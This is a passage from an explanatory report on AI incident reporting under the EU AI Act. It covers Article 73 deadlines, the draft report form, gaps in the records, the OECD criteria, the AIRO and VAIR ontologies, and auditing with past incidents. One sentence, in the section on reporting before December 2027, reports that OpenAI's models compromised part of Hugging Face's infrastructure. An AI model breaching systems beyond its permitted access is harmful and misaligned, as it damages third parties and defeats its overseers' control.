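- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several Member States

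Suppose the tool's maker learns on 1 March 2028 that its software has been ranking women lower for employers in France. It has until 16 March to report. If the fault is also affecting applicants in Spain and Italy at the same time, this could be a widespread infringement, which would make the deadline 3 March. If the maker does not yet know enough, it can submit an incomplete report and finish it later.

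After reporting, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives the examples of updating the software involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and changing log files. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, so it can still repair a dangerous fault quickly. An investigator should ask for a copy of the old version, because the repaired one may no longer reproduce the failure.

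The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect those rights. The Commission will therefore learn of incidents from across the EU, but Article 73 does not require it to publish them.

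The Omnibus created a different reporting route for systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a ranking tool whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The provider reports to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an Irish company's tool discriminates against applicants in Poland, the report goes to the Irish authority. The Omnibus does not require the AI Office to send it to the Polish authority, which supervises the Polish employer. Polish officials may have to learn of the problem from the employer, which has its own duty to inform them.

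### Where other laws already require reports

Article 73 of the AI Act requires less reporting where another EU law already covers the harm. For medical devices, it requires providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If the surgical robot injures a patient, its maker reports the injury under medical-device law. The maker would report under Article 73 if, for example, the robot's software worked less well on patients of a particular ethnic origin and this amounted to unlawful discrimination. Researchers who search only reports made under the AI Act will therefore miss most of the deaths and injuries that medical AI causes.

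The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under other laws. The Commission's draft names the EU's rules on critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and the digital resilience of financial firms. It also lists cases that would still be reportable under the AI Act, such as software that decides which areas lose electricity during a shortage and systematically cuts off poorer ones, or a lending model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

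The draft seems to apply this exemption too broadly. Article 73 exempts providers that are themselves subject to an equivalent reporting duty. An electricity company has to report a major outage, but the firm that wrote its load-management software may not have to. Yet the draft exempts providers of all Annex III systems for critical infrastructure from reporting anything except violations of fundamental rights. If the final guidance keeps this reading, the provider, which knows most about the software, would have no duty under Article 73 to report a blackout the software caused, and the two-day limit for infrastructure would rarely apply.

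Cars, aircraft and ships are outside Article 73 because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. If an autonomous bus like the one in Toyooka killed a passenger in the EU, the Act would not require a report. Machinery is now in this group too, although the older draft guidance still lists it as covered. The separate requirements for machinery, which must apply by August 2028, have to reflect Article 73.

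### The draft report form

Along with the guidance, the European Commission published a five-part draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*.

| Part | What the submitter enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Administration | Receiving authority and its reference number; dates of the incident, its detection and the report; type of report; category of harm; contact details; other laws under which someone has already reported the incident |
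| 2. AI system | Registration number in the EU database; name, description and intended purpose; model, serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions |
| 3. Incident | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, in free text; estimated number of users affected; whether a professional was operating the system; remedial actions; who first reported the incident |
| 4. Provider's analysis | Preliminary findings, first measures and planned investigations; later, the root cause; whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and still considers it adequate |
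| 5. Comments | Anything else |

The second part would supply the software version, which public databases usually lack. An authority can also use the registration number in the report to look up the provider's instructions for use. The registration field would stay empty for the surgical robot because Annex I products are not in the register.

A provider can mark its report as initial, follow-up or final, and must give the expected date of the next one. It can also close a case as "non-reportable" if it concludes that the event was not a serious incident, but it must explain why. These explanations would show authorities what each company counts as a serious incident and whether companies differ. The question about the risk assessment is also useful because it connects the incident to the Article 9 file. An auditor could usefully start with cases where the provider answered that the assessment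 was "still adequate" after a serious incident.

The form suits physical products better than software that makes decisions about people. It has fields for a batch number and a "manufacturer awareness date", but none for the general-purpose model inside the system. It also has a field for the number of *users* affected. The users of a tool that ranks job applicants are recruiters, but the people it harms are the applicants, so one provider might enter 3 and another 3,000 for the same event. The form has a box for infringements of fundamental rights, but no field for which right was infringed or which group of people was affected. It also has no box for a widespread infringement, even though this shortens the deadline from 15 days to two. Providers describe the cause in free text, so authorities that want to count how often a certain failure occurs have to sort thousands of descriptions themselves.

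A provider that submits the form does not concede that its system failed or contributed to the harm. This should make companies less reluctant to report early, but it also means a first report, like an entry in the AI Incident Database, is only a starting point for an investigator.

### What applies before December 2027

On paper, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which classify high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them and most of the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone the provisions on registration, post-market monitoring or Article 73 itself. The outline of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 73* page places registration in Section 5 of Chapter III and the other two in Chapter IX.

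Providers of systems already on sale almost certainly do not have to report yet. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The exemption in Article 111 for systems already on the market independently leads to the same result. Any ranking tool that harms an applicant in early 2027 must already be on the market, so its provider is exempt. Lawmakers did not state this conclusion in the Omnibus, and explicitly postponing Article 73 would have been clearer.

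Tests before sale may be an exception. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions and requires them to report serious incidents during those tests in accordance with Article 73. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 60, and Article 111 does not exempt systems still in testing, because they are not on the market. A company that tests a new ranking tool on real applicants in 2027 may therefore have to report if the tool discriminates, although it could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

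For now, authorities depend mostly on other reporting duties. Medical device makers already report injuries. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. The AI Act's reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models is also in force. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office after its models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. But the AI Act does not yet require anyone to report that a hiring tool already on sale has discriminated. Until December 2027, news coverage, complaints and court cases will remain the main sources of information about such harms.

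### What the official records will still miss

The largest gap in these records after 2027 will probably be for older systems. Article 111 exempts their providers from all of the Act's duties except the ban on prohibited practices, so they don't have to file incident reports, register the system, or keep a monitoring plan or technical file. If the maker of an exempt ranking tool for private employers learned in 2031 that the tool discriminates, it would have no duty to report this under Article 73. In the first years, a lack of official reports about hiring software may only mean that most employers are using exempt products.

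A significant change in design ends the exemption, but it may be hard to tell when one has occurred. Recital 177 of the Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so if its maker retrains it every year on new applications, an investigator has no original plan to compare the changes with. The maker also has a reason to describe each change as minor. An auditor of an older system should therefore ask for its version history first, because it may determine whether the other records are required.

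Police, migration and border authorities use some of the systems that can do people the most harm, but providers enter these in a restricted section of the register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Unlike public entries, these entries omit the description of how the system works, the instructions for use and the summary of the deployer's fundamental rights assessment. The public could look up software that a city uses to detect welfare fraud, as in Rotterdam, but not a police force's tool for predicting who will reoffend. Secrecy has a purpose here because suspects could use details of a tool to evade it. The case for hiding that a tool exists and who made it is weaker, since those facts would seldom help anyone avoid detection but would help a defence lawyer know what to ask about.

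The AI Act does not require anyone to report near misses, because its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The Commission's draft guidance confirms that the Act contains no duty to report lesser incidents. Other laws are broader. Operators of critical infrastructure have to report events that could significantly disrupt an essential service, and medical-device law covers incidents that might have led to a death or serious injury. Outside the EU, the OECD counts hazards as well as incidents, and its definition of a serious incident also includes serious breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. The Commission wants to align its reporting with the OECD's framework where possible, but it cannot use guidance to add near misses to a definition that requires harm.

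Article 20 of the Act fills part of this gap. A provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, even if nobody has been hurt. If the maker of the ranking tool finds in a routine check that a new version some employers have already installed would reject most applicants over 50, it should report this before anyone loses a job opportunity. If it finds and corrects the fault before release, it does not have to inform any authority. Its own test reports may then be the only record of the fault, and the maker of a competing tool with the same weakness will not see them.

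## What a record must contain and how records are linked

Suppose an inspector has three reports about hiring software that ranked women too low: a news story, a provider's incident report and a complaint to an equality body. The inspector can tell whether they concern the same product only if all three give the product's name and version. To tell whether the cause was also the same, the inspector needs the reports to describe it in comparable terms. A list of fields for such records should therefore start from the questions auditors and inspectors have to answer.

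### The data that auditors and inspectors need

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard list of 29 criteria, or fields, for incident reports, seven of them mandatory. The table lists ten questions that arise in audits and investigations beside the closest criteria, with the mandatory criteria in bold.

| Question | Data the record needs | Closest OECD criteria |
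|---|---|---|
| Is this the system under review? | Name, version, registration number | Name and version |
| Could other products have the same fault? | Upstream model (the general-purpose model inside the system) and its version | Whether the incident is linked to the AI model |
| Who has the evidence and the legal duties? | Provider and deployer, in separate fields | Organisations that developed or deployed the system, in one field |
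| Would the fault matter in the present use? | Purpose and setting | Country, industry, business function, task, level of autonomy |
| Whom did it affect? | Groups and number of people, as distinct from users | Affected stakeholders; number affected |
| How bad was the harm? | Type and severity | **Type of harm; severity** |
| What should an auditor test? | Suspected cause, and how certain it is | **How the system relates to the incident**; links to training data or misuse |
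| How often does this happen? | Number of uses in the period | Breadth of deployment |
| How reliable is the record? | Source of each fact | **Submitter; supporting material** |
| Has anyone fixed the fault? | Corrective action and the repaired version | Action taken |

A record should name the upstream model because one fault can reach many products. If two companies build ranking tools on the same language model, a search by product name will not connect their failures. The record should also name the version in which the fault was repaired, so that an auditor can tell whether the copy under review contains the repair. Each fact needs its own source. One record might take its date from a court judgment, the number of victims from a campaign group and the cause from a company's blog, and an investigator would not trust these equally.

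To choose the criteria, Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidates from the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that supplied details the ten lacked. Every report must also have a title and a description, in addition to the mandatory criteria in the table.

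None of the seven mandatory criteria identifies the system, so a report can satisfy the framework without naming the product, the company, the country or the date. This is reasonable because anyone can submit a report, and a rejected applicant may know only that the decision was made by software. But a provider always knows the version of its own product. The framework already records whether the submitter works for the developer, uses the system or suffered the harm, and it allows authorities to make more criteria mandatory. An authority could therefore require the version from providers and leave it optional for everyone else. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) instead starts from mandatory reports, defining their standard contents and recommending that voluntary and citizen reports draw on them too.

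For the cause, the OECD framework offers six categories, and a submitter can choose more than one:

- direct cause
- contributing factor
- failure to act
- overreliance or intentional misuse
- human error
- failure to comply with the law

If a recruiter accepts a biased ranking without reading the applications, the rejected applicant might choose "direct cause" and the provider might choose "overreliance". Both could be right, but the framework has no field for how certain the submitter is. The GMF taxonomy handles this better because its annotators mark each cause as known or potential.

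The framework also records discrimination poorly. Its list of affected groups includes consumers, children and workers, but not women, ethnic minorities or disabled people, so an authority has to search the free text for them. It has four levels for scale of use, from a pilot project to deployment across several sectors or countries. These are too coarse for estimating a rate of harm. The framework has two advantages over the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and the Commission's draft form. Its severity scale starts at "hazard", so it can record near misses, and it includes an optional field for the steps that reproduce the incident.

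*Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) derives a longer list of questions from the Act's rules on technical documentation. The list covers what a provider should write down before any harm occurs, so it has no question about the date of an incident or the number of victims. But it includes useful questions about whether people's involvement with the system is intended, active and informed, and how much control they have over its output. For a ranking tool, the answers would show whether applicants know about the software. If they do not, an auditor can infer very little from an absence of complaints.

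### How an ontology joins records

A company may describe its product as "candidate screening" while a journalist writes about a "hiring algorithm". An auditor who searches for one phrase will miss records that contain only the other. An ontology, a formal, machine-readable definition of concepts and the relations between them, avoids this by giving each concept a fixed identifier. Whoever enters a record tags it with the identifier for the concept "ranking job applicants", and the original wording can stay in the text.

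Each fact in a record then becomes a three-part statement, such as "tool A – has purpose – ranking applicants" or "tool A – has model – model M". These statements form a network called a knowledge graph. If another record contains "tool B – has model – model M", software can connect the two tools even if no document mentions both. An ontology can also define some concepts as narrower than others. If it defines ranking applicants and filtering applications as kinds of recruitment decision, a search for recruitment decisions finds records of either.

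A person or a language model must still decide which identifier fits the original words. "Candidate screening" could refer to ranking applicants or to checking their criminal records. A wrong choice may be harder to notice than a missed keyword, because the record then looks properly classified.

### AIRO and VAIR

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin developed the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) while the AI Act was still a draft, and revised it over seven versions of the text. The main concepts hardly changed, but the number of specific ones kept growing. They therefore moved the specific concepts into a separate Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which they can update without changing the main ones.

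According to Golpayegani and colleagues, AIRO has 56 classes (kinds of thing, such as "AI system" or "risk control"), 61 object properties (relations, such as "has purpose") and three data properties (for values such as dates). VAIR adds 402 narrower classes. One half of AIRO describes a system and its use, the other half describes risks, and the relation "has risk" connects them.

The risk half forms a chain, which the ranking tool can illustrate.

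| Concept | Meaning in AIRO | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk | Training data from years when a company hired few women |
| Risk | Uncertainty about the system that could lead to harm | The tool may underrate women's applications |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of the risk | Qualified women do not reach the shortlist |
| Impact | The effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment | Women lose job opportunities |
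| Risk control | A measure that detects, reduces or removes any of the above | Rebalancing the data; reviewing rejected applications |

The chain shows an auditor where each control applies. Rebalancing the training data acts on the risk source, while having a recruiter review rejected applications acts on the consequence. If a provider's file contains only controls on the consequence, the tool still underrates women, and the outcome depends on whether recruiters notice. AIRO can also record the likelihood and severity of both the consequence and the impact, so a file can distinguish a common but minor harm from a rare but serious one.

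VAIR is much more detailed about uses than about harms. It has 118 purposes and 44 risk sources, but only five impacts and four consequences. Golpayegani explains that the laws and standards behind it contain little information about specific risks, and that these risks depend heavily on context. An auditor who wants to search by type of harm would have to extend VAIR or combine it with a harm taxonomy such as AIAAIC's. *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, the documentation by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, labels version 1 an "Unofficial Draft".

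Both ontologies are now also part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), maintained by a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main web standards body. The DPV began as a way to describe how organisations handle personal data, mainly under the EU's data protection law. The group widened the DPV's scope to AI by creating extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and by expanding its existing extensions for technology and risk.

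The Omnibus allows a fundamental rights assessment to refer to a data protection assessment. If both used identifiers from a common vocabulary such as the DPV, an authority's software could follow the reference and combine the two. This has hardly begun. Golpayegani and colleagues found only two studies that reuse AIRO through the DPV.

### Two definitions of risk

The AI Act's definition of risk covers only harm. ISO 31073, the risk management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good or bad.

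Under the ISO definition, the maker of a ranking tool could record a risk that the tool will save recruiters less time than expected, which would not normally count as a risk under the Act. The company could also treat discrimination mainly as a threat to its own reputation, and rate it low because few applicants would find out. Under the Act, the risk depends on how likely and how serious the harm to applicants is. An auditor who compares risk ratings from two companies needs to know which definition each used.

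AIRO adopts much of the ISO's structure but limits risk to possible harm. It also separates impact from consequence so that effects on people have their own category. These differences will matter if companies rely on ISO standards while most harmonised European standards are unfinished. Golpayegani cites an analysis that found the ISO's guidance on AI risk management valuable but insufficient for complying with Article 9.

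### A worked example: Uber's identity checks

Entry AIAAIC0756 in the AIAAIC repository concerns Uber's Real Time ID check, which used facial recognition to confirm that the person using a driver's account was the registered driver. According to *AIRO* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022), a driver whom the system failed to recognise twice in a row would lose their contract and their driver and vehicle licences. The system failed to verify a number of drivers from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic backgrounds, and some drivers unfairly lost their work.

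The researchers entered these facts by hand as an AIRO graph. Its main contents were:

| Concept | Value for Uber's system |
|---|---|
| Technique | Machine learning |
| Domain | Employment |
| Purpose | Biometric identification of drivers to decide on ending contracts |
| Application | Facial recognition |
| User | Uber driver |
| Subject | Uber driver from a minority ethnic background |
| Environment of use | Work-related relations |
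| Developer | Uber |
| Risk source | Bias in the algorithm's training |
| Risk | Inaccuracy in identifying minority ethnic drivers |
| Consequence | Failure to identify some of these drivers |
| Impact | Unfair dismissal |
| Area of impact | Non-discrimination |
| Control | Manual review |
| Severity of impact | No information |

This record is more useful than a news story, because an auditor of another identity check could search for every system with the same risk source or area of impact. But it has serious gaps. It gives biased training as the risk source without showing who reached that conclusion or on what evidence. It lists manual review as a control, but it does not show whether anyone reviewed the disputed cases or why the review did not prevent the dismissals. The researchers found no information on severity, and their results include no software version, likelihood or test report.

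They then queried the graph for every AI system with a recorded technique, domain, purpose, application, user, subject and environment of use. For Uber's system, the query returned the values in the first seven rows of the table. If the Uber record had lacked any one of these, such as the environment of use, the system would not have appeared in the results, so an investigator who writes such a query should make most of the fields optional.

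From these results, the researchers judged by hand that the system would be high-risk under the draft Act, both as biometric identification and as a system for deciding whether to end a working relationship. Their later work reduces the seven concepts to five. The documentation page, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, lists them as questions, which for Uber would have roughly these answers:

- **Domain:** employment
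- **Purpose:** deciding whether to end a driver's contract
- **Capability:** facial recognition
- **Deployer:** Uber
- **Subject:** Uber's drivers

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships, whatever technology they use. Uber's check therefore falls within it on the basis of domain and purpose alone. In their 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues rely only on this point and no longer mention biometric identification, possibly because the final Act excludes from that category systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be.

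Replacing "user" with "deployer" is also an improvement. The 2022 query returned the driver as the system's user, but Uber would have most of the legal duties for its use.

The answer depends heavily on how someone describes the purpose. Uber's check was meant to stop people from using other drivers' accounts. If a record gave only "account security" as the purpose, the same five questions would probably not lead to point 4(b). The researchers reached their result because they also included what happened to drivers who failed the check. An auditor should therefore compare the purpose in a provider's file with the decisions deployers make with the system. Even a correct match does not settle whether the system is high-risk, because the provider may rely on one of the Act's exceptions, and applying those requires legal judgement.

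### Checking, searching and cataloguing

Software can apply such questions to thousands of records if the answers are stored in a graph. Golpayegani's thesis uses three existing W3C technologies for this: SHACL to check records against rules, SPARQL to search the records, and DCAT to build catalogues.

**SHACL** (the Shapes Constraint Language) lets an authority write rules about what a graph must contain. A simple rule might require every AI system to have at least one provider, and the software would list the records that break it. Golpayegani also wrote rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The rule for police profiling, for example, combines all five concepts: the domain must be law enforcement, the purpose must be detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, the capability must be profiling, the deployer must be a police force or similar body, and the subject must be a person.

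Under these rules, a system fails the check if it meets the conditions for being high-risk and passes otherwise. The rules are written this way because SHACL produces a detailed report only when a check fails, and that report can identify the relevant point of Annex III. Golpayegani tested each rule on two invented systems, one that met the conditions and one that did not, and built a free web tool in which users choose the five answers from lists. The rules exist for both a draft and the final version of the Act. An authority could use the same method to see which existing systems would become high-risk if the Commission extended Annex III.

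**SPARQL** is the query language used in the Uber example. It can list facts or return a yes or no. One of Golpayegani's queries checks whether a system has any logging measure that addresses harm to the right to non-discrimination. A "yes" means only that the provider recorded such a measure, so an auditor still has to check whether it works. SPARQL can also combine graphs held in different places, so a query could start with a hiring tool and retrieve the documentation of its upstream model if the model's developer publishes it in a compatible format.

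**AICat** is Golpayegani's extension of DCAT, the W3C's standard format for data catalogues. An AICat entry can give a system's name, provider, deployer, purpose, market status and countries of availability, most of which the Act requires for its public register. AICat can also hold separate entries for models and data sets, linked to the systems that use them. This would let an investigator who discovers a fault in a model find all the registered systems that use that model.

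The official register alone will not support that search, because the Act does not require providers to list the models their systems contain. The Act requires the register to be machine-readable, but it does not require AICat's format. AICat also leaves out longer descriptions, such as the findings of a fundamental rights assessment, so it would help an investigator find a system but not understand how it failed.

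### How far anyone has tested these tools

The direct evidence for AIRO and VAIR comes mostly from a few examples. Golpayegani and colleagues (2026) modelled three systems: a fictional tool for supervising online exams, Uber's identity check, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence. They chose the two real cases partly because detailed documentation was available. The examples therefore show that AIRO can represent well-documented cases, but they do not test it on the short, incomplete reports that fill most incident databases. The researchers acknowledge that this evaluation was limited. They also ran automated checks for logical consistency and common design errors, but these do not measure whether a graph helps an auditor find more problems.

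As further evidence, they reviewed 63 studies that cite their earlier paper on AIRO and 58 that cite their earlier paper on VAIR. Ten studies appear in both groups, so there seem to be 111 separate works. Most mention the ontologies only as background or related work. Twenty-two of the studies citing AIRO and eight of those citing VAIR reused an ontology, but "reuse" includes treating it as a reading list of concepts. Fourteen of the studies citing VAIR adopted its legal analysis, more than used the vocabulary itself. Two studies evaluated the researchers' contributions.

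IBM researchers have also reused AIRO in tools connected with the company's AI Risk Atlas, a machine-readable catalogue that sorts risks by whether they arise in training data, inference (when the model processes new input), output, non-technical matters or AI agents. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five questions in a series of papers and checked them with AI practitioners and compliance experts while designing an impact assessment template. In another paper, they put definitions from AIRO and VAIR into prompts for a language model that analysed harms in AI incidents. This suggests that people outside the original team find the concepts usable, but the review names no regulator that has used them in an investigation.

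The most relevant experiment concerns questions about rules, not incidents. Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, had language models build knowledge graphs from the AI Act, a US framework for managing AI risk, and a list of security risks in applications that use language models. One graph used categories from AIRO, and in the other the models could invent their own. Five models then answered 42 questions with each graph and without any documents. Some questions required only a definition, while others required judging whether a piece of code complied with a rule or comparing all three documents. A separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

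All five models did better with a graph, by 0.17 to 0.55 points. The gains were most consistent on questions that required the exact wording of a rule. Formal categories gave no clear advantage. The graph with invented categories did better for three models, and the AIRO graph did better for two. But the test of AIRO was limited, because Baldwin and Ghanavati used only seven of its classes and merged hazards and threats, which AIRO treats as sources of risk, with risks. This removed part of the chain that would help an auditor trace a risk to its cause.

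The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the graphs, because models given a graph also received the passages it was built from, while the comparison model received no documents. An ordinary text search might have produced much of the same gain. Baldwin and Ghanavati cite *GraphCompliance* (2025) as evidence that systems with graphs outperform text-only ones on compliance tasks, although it covered a single policy. Neither result shows that graphs help people, as the 2026 experiment included no auditors or developers.

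One failure is directly relevant to linking incident records. When the researchers asked which requirements in all three documents applied to unbiased training data, the answer based on the AIRO graph missed the security document's entry on data poisoning (deliberately corrupting training data). Discussions of poisoning and bias share few words, and the software had not connected the two concepts. An ontology can solve this problem only after someone has recorded that they are related. The smallest model also did worse on some complex questions with a graph than without one, because it could not use the search tools properly.

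### Formal vocabularies or simple shared forms

A short form is much easier to adopt than a formal vocabulary. A small company or a rejected applicant can fill in a title, a description and a few menus without knowing what an ontology is, and menus already give consistent answers that an authority can count. With a formal vocabulary, specialists have to maintain the terms as the law changes, and someone has to translate each report into them. A bad translation may look more precise than the original evidence.

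Language models weaken the case for a detailed vocabulary in some tasks. If a model can read a hundred reports and recognise that "candidate screening" and "hiring algorithm" refer to similar products, an auditor looking for relevant cases may not need anyone to classify them first. The success of the invented categories in Baldwin and Ghanavati's experiment also suggests this.

But invented categories are less suitable for statistics and legal rules. In that experiment, one model created 21 entity types and another created 47 from the same three documents. If the French and Polish authorities each let a model choose its own categories, they could not simply add up their figures for biased training data. An authority also needs fixed definitions for automatic checks, because a company should be able to find out in advance which answers will make its product high-risk.

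A short form for the people who report, backed by a formal vocabulary, would probably work best. The menu for the type of harm could store DPV identifiers without showing them to the person reporting, and specialists could add the full chain from risk source to impact for cases that merit investigation. This would also let authorities start collecting reports before they agree on every definition.

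The form should require facts that are hard to reconstruct later. An authority can reclassify a description years afterwards using a better vocabulary or language model, but it may never recover the software version, the upstream model or the source of a claim if the first report left them out. For the AI Act's serious incident form, adding fields for the upstream model and the certainty of the cause would therefore be more urgent than adopting AIRO in full.

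## Using past incidents in conformity assessments and audits

Under the AI Act, providers must identify known and foreseeable risks, and notified bodies can demand further tests, so both have reason to look up what went wrong with similar systems before a new one goes on sale. However, incident databases do not appear in either of the Act's own assessment procedures, internal control and assessment by a notified body.

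### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the Act specifies who assesses a system. The table combines the original article, as reproduced by the European Commission, with the Omnibus amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Emotion recognition software |
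| Annex III, biometrics, in all other cases | A notified body | The same software, if its provider applied only part of a standard |
| Annex III, the other seven areas | The provider | Applicant-ranking tool |
| Annex I | Whoever product law prescribes, usually a notified body | Surgical robot |

Providers in the other seven areas must assess their own systems. A company could hire a private auditor for its ranking tool, but it could not get a notified body's certificate under the Act. Hartmann and colleagues explain that lawmakers assumed providers were best placed to evaluate such complex systems. That assumption is right about providers' knowledge of their systems, but it overlooks that they have the most to lose from a bad result.

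If the Commission extended outside assessment to these areas, it would have to build the capacity first. The Omnibus added a list of codes that define which systems a notified body may assess. For Annex III, the list covers only remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. There is no code for hiring, credit scoring or education.

Outside assessment of Annex I products became somewhat stricter in July 2026. The assessment of the surgical robot must now also cover the provider's quality management system, and the notified body can carry out periodic audits afterwards. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

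### What an outside assessor can inspect

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes several powers, besides access to a system's documents and data, that a notified body can use to follow up past incidents. The provider's application must list every AI system covered by the same quality management system and include the technical documentation for each. An assessor who finds a known fault in one product can therefore check whether the others share it. The assessor can also visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and run new tests during periodic audits.

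If a system fails its conformity assessment because of its training data, the notified body must explain in detail in its refusal what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The refusal would be a valuable record for a knowledge base because it would link a specific fault in the data to a product before anyone was harmed.

Assessors can draw on past incidents when they use their power to demand further evidence or tests. For example, an assessor who has read that a face recognition system failed more often on dark-skinned people can ask the next provider for error rates by skin colour.

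Nobody has this power over a ranking tool before it goes on sale. The provider's checks under internal control cover only its own systems and documents (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the checks in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). Whether anyone looks at other companies' failures depends on how thoroughly the provider manages risk.

### The state of the standards

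After CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, publish a standard for the Act, the European Commission checks whether it reflects the law accurately. If the Commission finds that it does, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The standard carries a presumption of conformity only after this step, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed this process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, intended mainly to help providers comply with Article 17.

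The risk management standard is more relevant to past incidents, but it is still under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026. Under the draft, a provider identifies hazards and the scenarios in which they could cause harm, estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system, and chooses controls. The provider continues to collect and review information after the system is sold.

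The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. Like the Act, it does not specify acceptable levels, so an auditor will not find the right limit on unequal treatment in the standard.

CEN and CENELEC may publish urgent AI standards without a final vote if the comment round goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from that round are then held for the next version. If someone asked for a clearer duty to search incident records, that duty might not appear until the second edition. The German electrotechnical association VDE describes a forthcoming conformity assessment standard, prEN 18285, that is meant to list the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. That list would be a natural place to mention searches of incident databases.

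The delay affects who assesses biometric systems. A provider can choose internal control if it applies the standards for the Act's technical requirements, such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. EN 18286 does not count because it covers quality management, which belongs to a different part of the Act. If neither the other standards nor equivalent specifications exist by December 2027, every provider of a biometric system in Annex III will need a notified body to assess it.

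### When a published incident makes a risk "known"

The Act does not define when a risk is "known" or "reasonably foreseeable" under Article 9. No court has interpreted the requirement, since it does not yet apply.

"Known" could mean known to the provider or known in the field. Under the first reading, a provider would benefit from never searching an incident database, because it would know of fewer risks. The second could be unreasonable, because nobody can read every entry in the OECD's monitor. A sensible middle position is that a provider should know what a competent search for similar systems would have found on the day of the assessment.

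The draft risk management standard offers some support for this. It defines the state of the art as the technical capability reached at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". One newspaper report about one product is hardly a consolidated finding. But researchers have documented bias in commercial face recognition products, and incident databases contain further cases, so a provider of such software could not credibly call that risk unknown.

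For less established risks, "reasonably foreseeable" probably matters more than "known". Even an unproven allegation can make a risk foreseeable if it describes a plausible way for the system to cause harm. It is much weaker evidence of how likely that harm is in another product. A provider may therefore conclude that a published incident is irrelevant or that the risk is negligible, but should be able to explain why.

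Incidents can also show how people misuse a system. The draft standard's definition of foreseeable misuse covers intentional and unintentional behaviour by all types of user. If employers have repeatedly let a ranking tool reject applicants automatically, even though its instructions required a human decision, the maker of a similar tool should expect some customers to do the same.

Post-market monitoring concerns the provider's own system, so an incident involving a competitor's product that is published after the assessment might not enter the file until the next full review. An auditor should therefore check whether the monitoring plan includes regular searches for incidents involving similar products, and who decides what to do with the results.

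### Comparing incidents with a risk file

Auditors generally assume that they can consult a knowledge base of documented risks, but Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, found that such a tool is difficult to obtain for machine learning. They adapted a procedure from the auditing of information systems, with phases for planning, fieldwork and reporting. Past incidents could fit into those phases in six steps, the first three of which belong to planning:

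1. **Describe the system.** The auditor notes its purpose, technology, version, upstream model and deployers, the people it affects, and what deployers do with the output.
2. **Retrieve comparable incidents and risks.** The auditor searches for each important characteristic separately, so that incomplete records also appear. Saving the search terms and the date lets someone else repeat the search.
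3. **Judge relevance.** After reading the original reports, the auditor asks whether the same cause could exist in this system and whether the same harm could follow.
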